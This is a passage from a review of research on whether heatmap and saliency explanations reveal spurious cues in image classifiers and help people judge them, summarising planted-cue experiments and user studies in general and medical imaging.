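### Cues planted by the experimenter

Successes like these can't show how often heatmaps fail, because nobody knows which cues went unnoticed. To measure how often they fail, researchers plant a cue and check whether the maps reveal it. They first have to make sure the model uses the cue, since it may learn the proper features instead. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) ensures this by randomly changing some labels, so that the original features predict them less well, and adding a watermark that predicts the new labels. A model can then reach high accuracy only by using the watermark.

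Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues (a hospital's initials, vertical stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue appeared in only one category of image. The initials, for example, appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

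The researchers checked whether a model relied on a cue without using heatmaps. They added the cue to images that the model had placed in other categories. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's category, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and category.

They then tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. For images with the hospital's initials, the table gives the structural similarity between each method's maps and an ideal map that marks only the initials. High similarity is correct for a model that relies on the initials but is a false alarm for a normal model.

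| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, reliant model | Dogs, normal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the initials when the model relied on them, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, but they also marked the initials when the model did not use them. For dogs, the plain gradient map was closer to the ideal when the model did not use the initials than when it did. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in every column, so its high scores on models that relied on the initials are weak evidence that it detects reliance.

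A user who doesn't know the cue may look only at images without it, so Adebayo and colleagues used such images to compare models that relied on the cue with normal models. The similarity between the two models' maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not reliably alert a user. This doesn't follow from the numbers alone, because by the paper's rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean that two maps look only weakly alike. The better argument is that a user usually has one model, with no normal version to compare it with, and wouldn't know what a difference meant.

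Background blur was the hardest cue, and all the methods struggled to indicate it reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A heatmap shows only location, but the model was using the background's lack of sharpness. If a heatmap highlighted the background, a viewer might just as well conclude that the model was using grass or furniture. Blurring also removes the edges that many saliency maps highlight.

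The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew that spurious cues were possible and others did not. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median ratings for models that relied on a cue were:

| Explanation | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
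| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people somewhat more cautious than no explanation did, but the typical participant remained undecided about a defective model. Only participants who knew about the cues and saw TCAV results rejected the model. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, such as a striped pattern, so somebody has to suspect a cue before TCAV can test for it.

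### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues object to the similarity measures in this experiment in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They constructed ideal heatmaps, which correctly marked the cue or the proper object, and random ones. The random maps scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, where the ideal maps scored 1. On the measures for unknown cues and false alarms, both kinds scored about 0.99. Because these measures barely separate ideal maps from random ones, they can't establish how well real maps work.

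They replaced the similarity measure with a classifier that predicts from a heatmap whether the model relies on a spurious cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 30. The score is the share of correct predictions, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

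| Planted cue | All test images | Images of the cue's category, cue absent | Images of other categories, cue absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small square in a corner | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps therefore contained information about the model's reliance on the cue, even for images without the cue and for noise with no particular location. This refutes the claim that the maps are useless in principle for detecting an unknown cue. It helps someone inspecting a single model less, because the classifier needed examples from 140 models already labelled as reliant or normal, and an engineer who could produce such a collection would already know the cue. The classifier may also have used subtle differences with no visible connection to the cue, and Cardozo and colleagues concede that people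 often can't see the information. Their result is compatible with the earlier study, in which the participants failed.

### Highlights on a mark the model never learned

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues is the most serious challenge to using heatmaps to find spurious cues. One group of models learned from photographs in which the watermark usually went with dogs, a second from photographs in which it was equally common on cats and dogs, and a third from photographs without it. There were 9,600 photographs and 25 models in each group. The models within a group differed in their starting weights and in how the photographs were split into training and test sets.

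The researchers computed maps for each test image with and without the watermark, using Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation), Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. They then measured the relative importance of the watermarked area:

average importance per pixel in the area / average importance per pixel in the whole image

A value of 1 means the area is no more important than the rest of the picture. In all three groups, the values centred on about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it. This is why the mark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while its link with dogs during training explained only 2% or 3%. The effect of that link was statistically reliable and in the right direction for every method, so an average over thousands of maps contains some evidence of what the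 models learned, but a person looking at a few maps would not be able to notice it.

Training made a larger difference in the third group, but the models that had never seen the watermark gave it the most importance. The comparison with the other two groups explained between 3% and 33% of the variation. An engineer who ranked the models by how brightly the watermark showed up would have suspected the wrong ones. The watermark may well have affected these models because it was new to them, but they couldn't have learned to associate it with dogs.

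Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to conspicuous features of the test image. An edge detector also gave the watermark extra importance. Reversing the colour code, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, left the pictures and the models' performance essentially unchanged. But the watermark then lowered the importance that SHAP and one version of LRP gave to its area. It did the same for Integrated Gradients in two of the three groups. This is consistent with these methods' formulas, which multiply by the pixel's value in some form. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance, perhaps because of its sharp edges.

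In a second experiment, the cue was the lightness of the whole picture. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Models trained on these scored 0.97 when the cue held and 0.64 when it didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. Every method except Deconvolution gave lightness an importance that depended mostly on how light the test picture was and hardly at all on how the model had been trained. Deconvolution came closer to the desired result, since it gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures only when lightness had predicted the category in training.

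The researchers tested only convolutional networks of one design, used each method's default settings, and did not include Grad-CAM. They also took the absolute values of the scores. Signed scores might have distinguished a model that counted the watermark as evidence for "dog" from one that the watermark merely disturbed. But absolute values are common in published heatmaps, so the results apply to maps that people see in practice.

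Clark and colleagues suggest that the copyright mark in the horse pictures may have lit up because it was conspicuous, and that its link with horses was a fortunate coincidence. In the original study, though, the deep network's heatmap for the same picture did not change when the researchers removed the mark. That counts against conspicuousness as a full explanation, although the researchers applied different versions of LRP to the two classifiers. The conclusion about the older model is secure either way, because it rests on the edited pictures.

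### Missed cues and false alarms

A missed cue occurs when a model relies on a spurious feature and the viewer of its heatmaps doesn't notice. A false alarm occurs when the heatmaps lead the viewer to suspect a feature that the model doesn't rely on. Missed cues can lead engineers to deploy a defective model, while false alarms can lead them to reject a sound one or spend time correcting a fault that isn't there.

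Some false alarms come from maps that correctly show which pixels affect the output. Suppose a watermark adds brightness m to a pixel on a dog's ear, whose own brightness is s, and that a neighbouring black pixel contains only m. A model can recover the ear by subtraction:

(s + m) − m = s

If m is 0.3, gradient times input gives the neighbouring pixel a score of −0.3. The model uses that pixel only to cancel the watermark. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor and point out that the model could get worse if it could no longer use it. A reader can't tell from the heatmap whether the model is cancelling the watermark or using it as evidence for "dog".

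Because heatmaps can miss spurious cues, a clean-looking map is weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 models rely on a spurious cue, and that the maps look clean for 60% of those models and 80% of the others. Then 18 reliant models and 56 sound ones have clean-looking maps, so a clean map lowers the risk of reliance only from 30% to 24% (18 of 74). Of the 26 models with suspicious maps, 12 are reliant (46%), so a suspicious map is a good reason to investigate a model further, but not enough to reject it.

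A defective model's heatmap can look clean for several reasons. The cue may be absent from the images the viewer examines. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright mark, so a viewer who checked five at random would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. The cue may also cover the whole picture, as lightness does, or lie in the same place as the feature the model should use, as signs of gender do in a person's face.

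Viewers can also overlook a cue that the maps do highlight. The deep network in the horse study, which seemed to be the sound one, also relied on a spurious cue. Before training, the researchers had padded the photographs into squares by repeating the border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain strips of blue sky, and the network learned to use them. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. They found it only after a program had grouped similar maps, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

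Averaging maps over many images doesn't solve the problem. In *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* (2022), Gozzi, Giacomello and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps of 200 randomly chosen chest X-rays, partly because DeGrave and colleagues had warned that maps of single images are not enough. The average was brightest over the lungs, and they concluded that the model did not use spurious cues at the borders.

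This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. If a marker had the maximum score of 1 in 20 of the 200 images and 0 in the rest, it would contribute only 0.1 to the average, and less if its position varied. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that combine maps over a dataset, because these methods assume that a cue contributes in the same place each time. A cue can also lie over the lungs. Clark and colleagues mention chest tubes, which models have used instead of signs of disease. Gozzi and colleagues may still be right, but editing the borders and rerunning the model would test their conclusion much better.

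### What has to follow a suspicious highlight

A heatmap is most useful for forming a hypothesis when the cue is visible, small and present in the inspected images, and when the viewer can recognise it as improper. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the older classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them and classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Water is a spurious cue if the model will ever have to recognise boats on land, but a heatmap cannot show whether it will.

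Programs can help search for spurious cues that a person would miss. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises the maps of a whole dataset in tables, and reports detecting spurious cues that were present in only a small fraction of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests whether the rankings of three models differ by more than chance would produce. Most searches for spurious cues lack such a test and go through maps one at a time.

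Another approach is to look for the cue in the training images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch that led a model to misclassify ships as dogs, then traced these mistakes back to regions of the training images. As the patch became more common in training, the method assigned it a growing share of the importance. Clark and colleagues failed to find this kind of response to learning in ordinary maps. In the 2025 study, however, the researchers knew which test images to examine because they had planted the patch.

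Once someone suspects a particular cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain it, and for the category it is supposed to indicate. Their maps often marked a cue that the model ignored, so a highlight there doesn't prove that the model relies on the cue. The engineer should count how often the cue occurs with each label in the training data. If it is equally common with every label, the model had little opportunity to learn it as a shortcut.

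The decisive test is to edit the cue. The engineer removes it from images that have it, adds it to images of other categories, and compares the effect with that of similar edits elsewhere, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their random patches. If the answers change with the cue in both cases, the model relies on it, whatever the heatmap showed. If the answers don't change, the model probably doesn't rely on the highlighted cue, unless another feature can take its place.

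The engineer should also test the model on data where the cue no longer predicts the label, to measure how much of its accuracy depends on the cue. Images from another hospital may not be enough. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and still pass the external test. The engineer therefore has to choose test images in which the cue and the disease are unrelated, for example by including as many men as women both among patients with the disease and among those without it.

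## How people read heatmaps in experiments

An engineer can find out whether a model relies on a suspected cue by editing the cue and rerunning the model. Most people who see a heatmap form an opinion of the model without running such a test, so the fourth premise is true only if those opinions tend to be right. Outside medicine, researchers have tested the accuracy of such opinions mostly on crowd workers, students and people with technical degrees.

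### Liking, trusting, predicting and deciding

Studies of heatmap readers measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people find the explanation clear or satisfying, whether they trust the model, whether they can predict what it will do with a new input, and whether they make better decisions than they would from the model's output alone. Researchers measure trust with ratings or by how closely people follow the model's answers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between trust, defined as psychological confidence, and reliance, defined as practical dependence on a system that performs consistently and whose outputs people can check.

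Heatmaps can increase people's trust in a classifier without improving their decisions. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and people have to accept or reject each label. Without heatmaps, they accept 70 of the correct labels and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With heatmaps, they accept 78 and 18. They accept 96 labels instead of 80, and would probably report more trust in a questionnaire. But they make 80 correct decisions in both cases, and with heatmaps they accept nearly twice as many wrong labels. A study that collected only trust ratings, or used only images that the classifier got right, would miss this overreliance.

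### Naming the class and rating the network

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies of this kind when they introduced Grad-CAM. In one, they chose photographs that contained two labelled kinds of object, such as a horse and a person, and made a map for one of them. They asked 43 crowd workers which of the two the map depicted. Workers answered correctly in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, and in 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, so adding Grad-CAM helped workers identify the class, though they were still wrong in almost 40% of cases.

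This study tested whether people can read the map. A worker could succeed by noticing that the horse was brighter than the rider on the map, without learning whether the network had labelled the photograph correctly or why it chose that label.

The other study came closer to measuring trust. It compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. Fifty-four workers saw a map from each network for the same photograph and rated which network was more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. On average, the workers favoured the more accurate network without having seen either network's accuracy.

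But Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so that workers would judge the maps instead of the answers. That is reasonable, but it left workers no wrong answers to reject. The study also compared only one pair of networks. If VGG-16's design produces neater maps, workers who preferred neat maps would have given the same ratings. The score of 1.00 for Guided Backpropagation makes this a real possibility, because its maps of ordinary photographs look much the same before and after training. Akula and Zhu found no such benefit when they compared three networks.

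A more recent study also asked people to name the class behind a map. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, worked with models that score how well a phrase matches an image. Such a model turns the phrase and the image into vectors and measures their similarity. The vectors for related words overlap, so a map for "sheep" can light up on a horse in a picture without any sheep. For methods that are linear in the text vector, at least approximately, Bilgiç and colleagues show that

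map for "sheep" = cos θ × map for "horse" + map for the part of "sheep" not shared with "horse"

Across the names of 1,000 image categories, the cosine of the angle between two text vectors averaged 0.59, where 1 would mean identical directions. The proposed correction removes the shared part from the text vector before computing the map. In a study with 200 participants, the corrected maps made people more accurate at naming the class, more confident, and more trusting of the explanation.

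The corrected maps are easier to read but may be less faithful to the model. The model computes its score for "sheep" from the whole text vector, including the part shared with "horse". If that part raised the score, a map that highlights the horse is accurate. The corrected map explains the score for an edited phrase. Participants rated their trust after learning which class was correct, so the ratings don't measure whether the maps would help them catch a wrong answer.

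### Predicting what a network will do

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people learn how a network behaves. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether the network VGG-16 would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported one that wasn't there in the other three.

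Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for the 12 examples. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph in question, so the maps could help only if people learned something from them that applied to a new image. Independently of this, half the participants saw the network's numerical scores for the examples.

Participants who saw heatmaps got 60.7% of their predictions right, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The difference is about half a standard deviation, or less than one extra correct answer out of 14. Heatmaps accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants (η² = 0.063). The numerical scores had no significant effect, and neither the heatmaps nor the scores changed how confident people felt.

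The benefit may well be real, but both groups performed poorly. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, although participants couldn't have known the proportion.

They also did worst on images that the network got wrong, where good predictions matter most. Across all participants, 79.4% of predictions were correct when the network was right, but only 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one that was. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%, which seem to describe the heatmap group alone. If they do, nearly all the benefit of the heatmaps came from images that the network got wrong. This would be encouraging, though people with heatmaps would still have been right less than half the time on those images. Alqaraawi and colleagues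 caution that they didn't design the study to compare the different kinds of image.

They suggest several reasons why viewers learned so little from the maps. When the network misses an animal, the map highlights almost nothing, so viewers can't tell what the network needed to find but didn't. A map that highlights an animal's ears doesn't show how far the score would fall if the ears were hidden, or whether they would affect the score from another angle. Properties of the whole image, such as contrast and lighting, may also cause mistakes, but a map can't highlight them because they have no specific location in the image.

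Some heatmaps help people predict a network's performance better than others. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME on 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 categories, participants studied three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of photographs in that category a ResNet-50 network would label correctly, and judged which of six more photographs it would get right.

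| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | Wrong judgements about single photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40% |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than either of the other methods, and to significantly fewer wrong judgements than LIME. But the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanations or their trust in the network. A company that chose a heatmap method by asking users how satisfied they were would probably have missed Grad-CAM's advantage.

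The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. A standard ResNet-50 labels 76% of photographs in the same collection correctly, according to *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022). If the photographs in the comparison were typical, someone who ignored the maps and assumed the network was always right would have misjudged about 24% of them, far fewer than any of the groups did. The study of colour scales by Labarta and colleagues also had no group without heatmaps.

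Kares and colleagues also found that automatic measures of map quality were a poor guide to usefulness. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven measures, but Grad-CAM helped people more. Better deletion scores went with better estimates of accuracy for two of the methods, while better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. There were only 12 categories, so these patterns may partly reflect which categories were hard to judge. Even so, engineers can't assume that a map that does well in a deletion test will help people most.

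### Making decisions with a heatmap

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested decisions directly by asking 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Depending on the group, participants saw the photograph alone, the photograph with a model's prediction, or the photograph with the prediction and an Integrated Gradients heatmap. Guessing ages suits this kind of experiment because people and models both do it moderately well and often disagree.

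The researchers kept the predictions the same and varied the quality of the heatmaps. Some participants saw correct maps of the model that made the predictions, which mostly highlighted the eyes, mouth and lines on the face. Others saw maps from a different model, trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age. A third group saw random blobs, unrelated to any model, around the edge of the picture.

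| What participants saw | Average error (years) |
| --- | --- |
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and correct heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and heatmap from the other model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction from a model introduced as "Pat" | 8.0 |
| Range of the model's three likeliest ages | 8.0 |

The model's average error was 8.5 years. Showing people the model's predictions clearly helped them, but adding a heatmap of any quality made no significant difference. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as showing people a correct explanation.

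Chu and colleagues also measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the model's prediction. None of the heatmaps changed trust significantly, even when the prediction was inaccurate, although bad heatmaps should have lowered it.

These results don't prove that heatmaps have no effect. The researchers chose group sizes to detect a one-year difference, so the study could easily have missed a true improvement of 0.4 years. For trust, the margins of error were wide enough to allow a shift of more than a year in either direction. As one would hope, errors were smallest with the correct map and largest with the random map. But if heatmaps reliably let people judge when to trust a model, replacing a correct map with random blobs should have had an obvious effect.

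The study also found signs of overreliance. When a person would have guessed well and the model was far off, seeing the model's prediction could make the person's guess worse. This effect was statistically significant in the group shown correct heatmaps, so the heatmaps did not protect them from the model's mistakes.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, 2021) reached a similar result. It tested how well people classify images together with an AI system, using both ordinary photographs and images altered to fool the system. On everyday categories, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. On the harder task of distinguishing dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI system alone. Automatic scores of heatmap quality correlated poorly with how well people and the system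 did together.

On dog breeds, adding a person and a heatmap made the system worse. The heatmap may not be the cause, because people who can't recognise the breeds may overrule correct labels with or without one. The result still matters to a manager deciding whether people should have the final say, since the heatmap didn't make up for the participants' lack of knowledge.

Other types of explanation have been better at helping people notice wrong answers. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen built classifiers that compare a photograph with training images and base their decision on five pairs of matching patches. A user sees the matched patches, such as a bird's beak next to the beaks of birds from the predicted species, and decides whether the label is correct. About 60 people tested each type of explanation on each of two image collections, and half the labels in the pool were wrong. The matched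 patches helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than any other explanation in the study.

The study did not include heatmaps, so it doesn't measure their disadvantage, but it does show that people can use a visual explanation to catch errors. Unlike a heatmap, a matched patch gives them an example of what the predicted class looks like in the same place. The classifier also used the patches to decide, so they are less likely to misrepresent its decision.

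### When highlighting helps

The most favourable recent result for highlighting comes from work on documents. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about a scanned page, such as which university a letter mentions. The system first produces a heatmap of the areas relevant to the question, then draws a rectangle where it predicts the answer will be. It crops away or blacks out the rest of the page before reading the answer, so the rectangle shows which part of the page the answer came from.

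Seventeen participants, mostly students, saw six of the system's answers with the heatmap and rectangle. They accepted 88% of the correct answers and rejected 91% of the wrong ones. For six more questions, the researchers hid the system's answer and asked participants to work it out from the page and its highlights. Participants identified the system's answer 88% of the time when it was correct and 15% of the time when it was wrong.

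These results concern decisions and are much better than those for photographs, but the study had no group without highlights. Many of the questions have an answer printed on the page, so participants might have caught most of the mistakes by reading the page themselves. The first test also included only two wrong answers, which gives 34 judgements in all.

The rectangle also seems to have been more useful than the heatmap. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average of 6.0 to the statement that the rectangle helped them verify the answer. They gave 3.7 to the statement that the heatmap matched where they would have looked, and 5.3 to the statement that it sometimes looked plausible but highlighted irrelevant areas.

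The rectangle probably works because it makes the answer easy to check. If the system answers "$100,000" and draws a box around that figure in a budget, the reader can see whether it is the right line. A highlight on a dog's ears doesn't help someone check the answer if they don't know how the ears of the two breeds differ. If this is right, highlighting helps when it leads people to evidence they can judge for themselves, and how the model works internally matters less.

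Experiments with text support the same conclusion. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people could improve an email classifier after seeing how much each word counted. Ribeiro and colleagues had people remove seemingly irrelevant words from a text classifier, which then performed better on new data. A reader can easily tell, for example, that "Posting" has no bearing on religion. Alqaraawi and colleagues object that Ribeiro's studies had no comparison group without explanations, so people might have done as well by other means. The classifiers were also far simpler than a deep network for images.

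### What leads readers astray

Researchers have proposed several psychological reasons why heatmaps might mislead people, but the evidence for them is uneven. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who thinks the label "dog" is correct might take a highlight on the dog as support and dismiss a highlight on the wall as noise.

A proper test would record people's opinion of the label first and then show them heatmaps that either fit it or don't. None of the experiments described here did this, but one comment from the age-guessing study is suggestive. A participant who saw random heatmaps noticed that they were poor at finding the face, but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This person accepted the heatmaps because the predictions seemed right, although the heatmaps were supposed to help people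 judge the predictions. We can't tell from one comment how common this is.

Another proposal is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. The best evidence comes from a study of text by Lai and Tan, summarised by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which people tried to spot fake reviews with the help of a classifier. Highlighted words made them trust its predictions more, even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

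Chu and colleagues ran a similar test with heatmaps, and their random maps did not significantly raise trust. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious about defective models. The effect may therefore not carry over from highlighted words to heatmaps, or it may be too small for these studies to detect. Kares and colleagues cite a review by Rong and colleagues, which found that explanations raised trust in only about half of the studies that compared them with no explanations or random ones.

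People seem to rate even random heatmaps fairly highly when they judge the explanation itself. In the age-guessing study, participants gave random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for correct maps. The question combined two qualities, so some people may have meant only that the colours were easy to follow. But the small gap fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that such ratings measure only plausibility.

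People may also supply a human reason for whatever the map highlights. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested part of this by asking participants which features the network was sensitive to. Features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or fur, made up 54.6% of those named by participants without heatmaps and 83.9% of those named by participants with them. The heatmaps' effect on the features people named was far larger than their effect on prediction (η² = 0.295, compared with 0.063). People who saw maps of horses mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often, and colour and background less often.

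The maps therefore changed people's beliefs about the network much more than they improved people's ability to predict it. The experiment can't show that those beliefs were wrong, because nobody knew which features the network used. The network may have relied on the legs, or on an edge pattern that happens to occur there. To test whether people invent a false reason, researchers would need to use a network that relies on a known cue in the highlighted area and ask participants what they think the cue is. Adebayo and colleagues used such a cue in their experiment with blurred backgrounds, but they mainly measured whether people would recommend the model.

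Highlighting words can sometimes correct the belief that a model reads text as a person does. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Springer and Whittaker in which people used a system that estimated the emotions in their writing. When highlights showed that the system only weighted individual words, users were disappointed that it ignored context. A heatmap on an image is less likely to have this effect, because a highlighted ear doesn't reveal that the network has no concept of an ear.

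### Can readers learn to rely on heatmaps less?

There is only weak evidence that training readers helps. Chu and colleagues gave participants only a short guide and say that extensive training might have changed the result. They also note that in earlier work on a different task, training people to interpret such explanations did not improve their performance when they could also see the model's predictions.

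Kares and colleagues prepared their participants more thoroughly, with an explanation of the method, a comprehension test they had to pass, and two practice rounds. Afterwards, 96% agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps, but participants then misjudged 37% to 40% of the photographs. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it left people overestimating their ability.

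Warnings have had little effect either. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, warnings lowered the median rating of defective models only among people who saw TCAV's measure of a named concept instead of heatmaps. This supports Alqaraawi and colleagues' suggestion that heatmaps should come with a more general measure, such as how strongly the network's score for "cat" depends on noses across many images.

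These experiments did not test showing heatmaps for different classes side by side, which is a promising idea. Seeing Rudin's maps for "husky" and "flute" together might stop a reader from treating the highlighted area as the reason for "husky". The closest evidence concerns other kinds of explanation. In Akula and Zhu's study, descriptions of edits that change the answer did better than heatmaps. In a study by Cai and colleagues, reported by Alqaraawi and colleagues, typical examples of the predicted class improved people's understanding of a program that recognises sketches. Comparisons with other classes did not always improve their opinion of the program, possibly because they exposed its limits, in which case a lower opinion may be a sign that the comparisons were useful.

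Another approach is to make people think before they see the model's answer. Chu and colleagues had one group guess the age, then see the prediction and guess again. An earlier study had found this effective, but here the average error was 8.5 years, about the same as for people who saw the prediction immediately. This group saw no heatmaps, so we still don't know whether guessing first would protect people from a misleading one.

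Reminders to verify an answer also need testing. Participants in the document study said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong (average agreement 5.8 out of 7). Indrehus and colleagues take this as a sign that their explanations don't cause blind trust. But people often say they will check things and then don't, and the study did not record whether participants checked the answers.

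Showing the model's uncertainty has slightly better support. In the age-guessing study, showing a range of likely ages reduced the average error as much as a correct heatmap did. When the model was far off, the range was the only one of the three most successful displays that did not significantly worsen the guesses of people who would have guessed well without help. The differences between the three displays were not statistically significant, so this advantage is tentative.

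A model's uncertainty can also determine whether the model or a person makes the decision. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen let their classifiers label the images on which they were most confident and gave the rest to people. This was more accurate than leaving all the images to either the classifiers or the people. It also reduces the number of explanations that people have to interpret, but nobody checks the answers that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

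## Heatmaps in medical imaging

Medicine is a favourable test of the fourth premise, that a reader who sees what the model used can judge whether to trust it. Crowd workers who see a highlight on a dog's ear often can't tell whether the ear is good evidence for the breed, but a radiologist who sees a red patch over a shadow on a lung can examine the shadow and decide whether it looks like a tumour. If highlighting helps when it leads people to evidence they can judge for themselves, doctors should benefit more than most readers. Mistakes are also more serious in medicine, since a doctor who accepts a false "no cancer" may send a patient home untreated.

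### Why a patch over a lesion persuades

Heatmaps for medical images use the same formulas as heatmaps for photographs. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier work that applied heatmaps to models for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays, appendicitis in CT scans and anaemia in photographs of the retina. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections called slices, so a program can colour one slice or the whole stack. With a photograph of a mole, the viewer checks whether the colour falls on the mole or on the skin, hair or ruler beside it.

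Heatmaps are appealing partly because they don't require specialists to outline abnormalities on thousands of scans, which takes a lot of time. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains that a heatmap could also help doctors see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, add that doctors cannot justify or contest a recommendation they don't understand.

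A heatmap patch over a lesion shows only a location. It resembles one doctor showing another where to look, but a doctor pointing at a lump can add that its edge is spiky and that spiky edges suggest cancer. The patch can still seem convincing because the doctor reading the scan has already found the lesion and the model seems to have found it independently, so each finding appears to confirm the other.

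Some systems report the highlighted area in words. *IHRAS* (2025) describes a program that writes reports on chest X-rays. A second network divides the X-ray into structures such as the heart and the left lung, and the program uses these to name the area that Grad-CAM highlights. The name sounds precise, but a doctor who reads only the name can't see how much of the highlighted area lay outside that structure.

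### How closely heatmaps match radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues measured how well heatmaps locate ten kinds of abnormality in a large public collection of chest X-rays. They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, and trained groups of 30 networks whose combined output gave the predictions. Outlines drawn by two radiologists served as the standard. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same abnormalities, so the researchers could compare the heatmaps' accuracy with theirs.

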